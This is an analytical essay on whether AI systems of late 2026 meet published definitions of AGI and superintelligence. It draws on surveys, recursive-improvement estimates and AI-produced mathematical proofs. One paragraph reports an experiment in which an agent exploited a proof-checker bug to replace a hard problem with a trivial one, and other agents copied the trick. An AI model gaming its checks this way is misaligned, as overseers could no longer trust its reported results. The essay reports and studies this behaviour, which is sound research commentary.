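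Machines can also form concepts that people didn't give them. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted some of its ideas that don't appear in human games and showed examples to four grandmasters. The grandmasters then did better at new positions based on the same ideas. This counts against any general claim that computers can't go beyond human concepts. But AlphaZero could play millions of games under known rules, and scientists have no comparable simulator for the laws of nature.

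If other mathematicians adopt the definitions in a model's proof and use them to solve unrelated problems, the model has probably contributed a concept as well as a result. This is a reasonable test for mathematics, but it may take years.

### The AAAI survey

These objections are common among AI researchers. The most quoted evidence is the AAAI survey, in which 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey drew 475 responses. Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About half were in North America, and about a fifth were students.

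News reports often changed the question's wording. TechSpot, for example, said it was about adding more computing power and data to current models. The original phrase, "current AI approaches", is broader and could include training models to reason or giving them tools. Someone could reject more computing power and data as a route to AGI but accept these other methods, so it is unclear exactly what the 76% were rejecting.

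Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered the ones on robots and other embodied AI. The 76% is therefore a share of the respondents who answered the question on AGI. There may have been far fewer than 475 of them, and they may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

The survey is good evidence that doubts about scaling were widespread in early 2025. It is weaker evidence that the doubts were correct, since most respondents didn't work at the companies building the largest models, and all of them answered before the progress of the next year and a half. No later survey seems to have repeated the question. The accompanying report's reasons for the doubts match the objections above. The Decoder lists them as difficulties with long-term planning, continuous learning, memory for past events, causal reasoning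 and interaction with the real world.

### DeepMind's four pathways

Genewein and colleagues accept much of this. They say there is a fairly broad consensus that pretraining and fine-tuning a model with fixed parameters, even with extra reasoning and tools, won't be enough for human-level AGI. But they think it quite possible that developers will fix the problems by adding to current systems rather than replacing them. They describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, which could all happen at once.

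| Pathway | How it would work | What could slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models, more data and more computation, including while answering | Shortage of good data; cost of chips and energy; diminishing returns |
| New paradigms | Different designs or training methods, perhaps learning from raw experience | Research gets harder as easy ideas run out; breakthroughs are unpredictable |
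| Collectives | Many AGI-level agents divide up work as a company or market does | Costs of coordination; similar agents may add little to one another; errors spread |
| Recursive improvement | AI improves the programs, data and organisation behind the next AI | Lack of reliable tests above human level; waiting for experiments and hardware |

Governments or companies could also choose to slow any of these, for example after a serious accident, although competition between countries would discourage this.

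Only the first pathway depends on the size of a model, and even there Genewein and colleagues expect parameter counts to grow more slowly than computing power, because very large models are expensive to run for long stretches of reasoning. The collective pathway doesn't need a more intelligent model, because developers could run millions of systems even if each one stopped improving at the human level. Whether that would be superintelligent depends on the task. A million competent programmers could test a million ideas, but it's less clear that discovering relativity would be possible for a million competent physicists who all think alike. Genewein and colleagues note that today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialisation is often superficial.

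An experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) shows why testing could become a serious obstacle. Agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others quickly copied the trick. Several agents objected without being told to, tried to alert the organisers, and finally staged a boycott. If a system improves itself against a flawed test, it will get better at exploiting the flaw, and people will find this much harder to notice once the system exceeds human ability.

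To estimate how fast all this could go, they use effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Chips improve about 1.5-fold a year for the same money, spending grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years and ten-billion-fold in ten. Only the three-year figure is plausible. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would rise more than 9,000-fold in a decade. Starting from $100 billion a year, it would exceed $900 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. They anticipate this objection and point out that improvements in hardware and algorithms alone would still make a fixed task about a million times cheaper after ten years, though this wouldn't guarantee any new abilities.

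### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

Recursive improvement could change these rates. Suppose AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of the total research effort so far doubled the efficiency of AI software r times. Doubling that efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers.

If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the one before. If r is 2, the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much total effort, but the workforce has doubled, so it takes about 30% less time and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times the effort and takes twice as long, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) estimate that r is roughly 1.2, but this is so uncertain that r could easily be below 1.

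The calculation also assumes that thinking can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far this is true from data on AI companies. Extra researchers could readily replace experiments in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the need for experiments to grow along with the leading models.

On the other side, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That increase took half a century. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months, or somewhat later on a fixed budget, because part of the tenfold growth comes from spending more. Ideas could therefore become much harder to find without stopping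 progress, as long as the artificial researchers were good enough.

In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and AI tools were allowed on a randomly chosen half. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, though afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. METR repeated the study with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that ten of the same programmers seemed to take about 18% less time with AI. The margin of error included no effect, but the true saving was probably larger, because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

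These trials measured programming, which is only part of research. A more direct example of feedback is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for better programs. In 2025 it made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened their training by 1%. This is a case of AI improving AI, but it also shows that a large improvement to one part can have a small effect on the whole.

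The strongest evidence so far is METR's estimate, mentioned earlier, that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mainly because of AI. An effect that large would fit two years of progress into one. But the estimate is imprecise, and AI's contribution is hard to separate from those of more chips and better ideas.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that each speedup leads to another. Amdahl's law applies here too. If programming is half of the work and becomes almost instantaneous, research goes twice as fast and then stays at that speed until AI can do the rest, such as choosing which experiments to run. Until then, a new generation of models would raise the pace very little. If it doubled the pace again, with no matching increase in chips or staff, that would be good evidence of feedback that could lead from AGI to superintelligence.

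## Do the systems of late 2026 meet the definitions?

Feedback between generations of AI might produce a superintelligence later, but the claim is about a kind of model that already exists. Testing the claim requires choosing which systems to evaluate and comparing them with people.

### The leaders and the trillion-parameter models

The strongest released model in late November 2026 was probably Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives it 65 points on version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. That comparison omits nine tasks on which a substitute model had taken over from Fable. The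 three models are close enough that the verdicts below should be the same for any of them.

Among the open models with about a trillion parameters, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores highest on the same version of the index, at 30. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46, but it has nearly three trillion parameters. The models known to have about a trillion parameters are therefore far behind the leaders, whose sizes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't disclose.

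Price is a poor guide to a model's size. OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than it did for GPT-6 Astra, which scored about five points lower. The lower price could be due to a smaller model, better software, cheaper chips or a thinner profit margin.

Each of the three leading scores comes from the model's highest and slowest reasoning setting, so it probably overstates what the model could do in real time.

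OpenAI and Anthropic also have stronger models that they haven't released, and those models produced the most impressive mathematical results. It seems fair to count these results, because if the unreleased models don't meet a definition, the released ones presumably don't either.

### Mathematics

In 2021, OpenAI gave the same test of simple word problems to a language model and a group of children aged nine to twelve. The children scored 60% and the model 55%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, remembers jumping up and down at the result in Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*.

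In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can lead to unlimited speeds in a finite time. The institute accepts an answer to any one of four versions. OpenAI's proof covers a fluid driven by a smooth outside force and leaves open whether the same thing can happen without one.

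OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 had worked for the whole 88 hours, each would have averaged about 41 tokens per second, an ordinary speed for a chatbot. A single agent would have needed about a century to write that much at the same rate. The search was quick because OpenAI ran so many copies at once, and a faster model would have mattered much less.

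OpenAI's staff also helped by giving different groups different versions of the problem, moving more agents onto it after a success with a related problem, and passing the best ideas between groups.

How much the agents relied on other people's work is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions and did not get an answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models. If the proof drew on two experts' unpublished ideas, it is weaker evidence of superhuman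 ability. OpenAI also began its effort after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and knowing that a problem can be solved is a useful hint.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved on the day of the announcement. Nearly a month later, mathematicians were still working out whether the proof was correct and whether it taught them anything, according to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*.

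On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems, that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. This is in some ways more impressive than the Navier–Stokes proof, which took a swarm of agents and a great deal of money. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximate solutions computers can find efficiently. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent panel OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

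Not all of the proofs have been checked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can say how the model would compare with a mathematician who tried all the same problems.

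Originality is another difficulty. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. A person who did this would still have solved the problem, but with more help than readers would have realized.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest single result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the points where the zeta function equals zero. Under the hypothesis, all of these points except the negative even integers have real part 1/2, which controls how prime numbers are distributed.

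An unreleased version of Claude tried more than 600 approaches in the summer of 2026 without finding a proof, but it improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Within a couple of months, Youness Lamzouri, a mathematician at the University of Lorraine, confirmed the improvement by a more intuitive method and went further. So in this area people could still build on Claude's work and surpass it.

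On 20 November, Alpöge released a full proof, which he had found with an internal version of Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, far too much for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

1. Experts confirmed that the formal statement means the same as the Riemann hypothesis.
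2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The last check addresses the worry about using one computer to verify another's work. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean relies on a small core program that applies fixed rules of logic, so it has little in common with a language model. A bug in one version of that core is unlikely to appear in the others. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the work on his university's computers and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A mistake is still possible, but it would have to get past all of these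 programs.

Understanding the proof will take much longer. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but the guide depends on thirteen assumptions it doesn't prove outright. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do this sort of work.

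The proof was a joint effort, though apparently an unequal one. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote in a note that Eisenstadt and Metz quote in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*.

Proving the Riemann hypothesis may not require AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. They are still checking it. If it holds up, at least one person could also prove the hypothesis, and the difference between him and the AI was partly who finished first.

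These results come close to DeepMind's standard in mathematics. AI helped settle the Riemann hypothesis within months, after mathematicians had failed to do so for more than 160 years. But Genewein and colleagues compare AI with tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years, and nobody has ever organized such an effort. Both companies also chose which results to announce, so the successes are a selected sample. AI seems to be better than the whole field at some famous problems, but the evidence doesn't show that it is better at mathematics overall.

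The Navier–Stokes proof took days and an average result from the October collection took hours, so the best evidence for superhuman ability comes from systems that were not reasoning in real time.

### Paid work, computer use and research

In office work, a model's results depend heavily on how the test defines the job. For GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience did typical tasks from 44 occupations. Other professionals then compared their work with a model's without knowing which was which. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the human expert in about 71% of comparisons. Each task came with its files and a clear brief, so the model didn't have to find out what the client wanted.

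The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested AI agents on 240 complete projects that freelancers had been paid to do, such as animations, small games and architectural plans. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, and in the first results, from October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Those results are too old to describe Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but they are still a reason for caution about GDPval, because models of about the same age did well on GDPval and very poorly on the Remote Labor Index.

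AI seems to do better at computer use. OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, has 369 tasks in ordinary programs, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. People completed about 72% of them, and the best model at the time completed 12%. By early 2026, companies were reporting scores close to the human one. But the people tested were students who hadn't used the programs before, so matching them falls well short of beating someone who uses a spreadsheet every day.

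AI's ability to do research determines whether it could improve itself without people. OpenAI assesses its own models for this ability, and GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that GPT-6.2 reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety framework. The article takes this to mean that the model can speed up research on its successors but still needs human supervision. According to Outlook India, no AI system has yet developed a successor entirely by itself.

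Many of the newest scores don't help compare AI systems with people. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled Fable 5.2's pass rate on a set of legal assignments. This is good evidence that Astra is better than Fable at such work, but it doesn't show how either compares with a lawyer.

Current systems fail any definition that covers physical work such as cooking, nursing or bricklaying. A language model has no body, and the robots that AI systems control are still clumsy compared with people.

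### The verdicts

The table applies each definition to the leading systems, including the unreleased ones. The last three rows are definitions of AGI.

| Definition | What it demands | Evidence that matters most | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity | AI research still needs human supervision, and many people write clearer proofs | Not met |
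| Bostrom, 1998 and 2014 | Much better than people in practically every field | Strong in mathematics, but weak or unproven in long projects, social skills and general judgement | Not met |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | No threshold, only a score | Nobody can calculate the score | Undecidable |
| Musk, 2024 | Smarter than any one human | No agreed way to weigh mathematics against memory or judgement | Undecidable |
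| Musk, 2025 | Smarter than any human at anything | One exception is enough, and there are many | Not met |
| SuperARC, 2025 | Abstraction and prediction without error | A sign error spoiled three manuscripts | Not met |
| Meta, 2025 | Better than humans in every way | The same exceptions as for Musk's 2025 definition | Not met |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Significantly better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Clear superiority in only a few areas | Not met |
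| Microsoft, 2025 | Great ability, perhaps in one field, in the service of people and within limits | Mathematics may qualify on ability, but proofs are no evidence of control | Undecidable |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Better than tens of thousands of experts at virtually all tasks | Plausible for some mathematical problems, and nowhere near it for most tasks | Not met |
| White House, 2026 | Whatever the law counts as AI | Any chatbot qualifies | Met |
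| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous, and better than humans at most economically valuable work | Needs supervision, and can't do most physical jobs | Not met |
| "Competent AGI", on Morris and colleagues' scale | At least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | GDPval suggests yes, while freelance projects and poor memory suggest no | Undecidable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's level in all ten abilities | Models still don't retain what they learn as people do | Not met |

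A model like MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores at most half as high as the leading models, so it almost certainly fails every definition they fail, and it has a weaker case under any definition where it's impossible to decide whether they qualify. Microsoft's definition could be an exception, since a model that is mediocre overall might be excellent in one field. So the White House's definition is the only one that a trillion-parameter model clearly meets.

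Almost no new test result would change the verdict of "not met" under Musk's 2025 definition. The verdict under Bostrom's definition might change, because it relies partly on tests of models that are now a generation or two old. If Fable 5.2 turned out to complete most freelance projects to a client's satisfaction, that would remove one of the main pieces of evidence that it doesn't meet Bostrom's definition.

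### One exception, or most domains

"Any human at anything" allows no exceptions, and good mathematical writing seems to be one. The model behind the October manuscripts can solve problems that defeated specialists, but plenty of mathematicians write more clearly. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of its papers "AI garbage". ACS Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who would have thrown one straight in the bin.

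Testers can easily show that a system fails a standard of this kind, but they can never confirm that it passes, because they can't test every task. Taken literally, the standard would also disqualify a system for trivial reasons, such as knowing less than a person does about how her own kitchen smells. Musk presumably means tasks at which both people and machines have a fair chance, but then someone has to decide which tasks those are.

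Requiring superiority in "most" domains avoids the silly exceptions but makes the answer depend on how the domains are counted. Suppose a system beats every human in mathematics and three other domains on a list of ten. It leads in 40% of the domains, so it fails. If the list instead counts algebra, geometry, analysis, logic and number theory separately, and the system leads in all five, the same system leads in eight of fourteen domains, or 57%, and passes. If mathematics stays whole and a domain where the system trails is split into five, with the system trailing in each, it leads in only four of fourteen, or 29%.

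There are more principled ways to count, and which one to use depends on the question. For questions about jobs, each domain could be weighted by the hours people spend working in it. Mathematics would then be almost irrelevant, since very few people prove theorems for a living. For the question of whether an intelligence explosion might be near, domains could be weighted by their importance to further AI progress, which would make mathematics and programming count for a great deal. Roughly speaking, the leading systems seem to fail badly on the first count and come close to passing on the second.

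### Who says superintelligence is arriving

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do over the next year would have great consequences. Outlook India reports that he pointed to progress in coding, scientific research and hard problem-solving, and worried about AI systems that build better versions of themselves. Wang is trying to build superintelligence himself, so he is well informed but also has a reason to exaggerate. His claim that it is "arriving" is also a forecast, so it doesn't contradict the "not met" entries in the table.

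Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence and doesn't sell it, was more alarmed by the Riemann proof. He called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. His point is that people had named this result in advance as a warning sign, so they shouldn't dismiss it now.

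That complaint is reasonable, but a sign isn't good just because it was named in advance. Understanding AI suggests that the ability to prove the hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. One plausible reason is that models can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, whereas a wedding happens only once and the guests may not say what went wrong.

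Others object to the word more than to the forecast. On their third-quarter earnings calls, Zuckerberg and Musk replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet did not. In *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* (Tom's Guide), the journalist Amanda Caswell argues that excelling in one field is not evidence of the same judgement in others. She thinks a company using the word should say what it measured, who measured it and whether the result holds outside the test. The ACS Information Age article, written by a mathematician, adds that impressive mathematics helps OpenAI suggest that AGI is close, which is useful before a stock market launch.

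The sceptics are right about the present, but their side has a poor record on timing, at least in mathematics. According to Understanding AI, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A panel of experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the prize problems by the end of 2026. This record is probably a reason to be less confident that AI will need another twenty years to plan a wedding.
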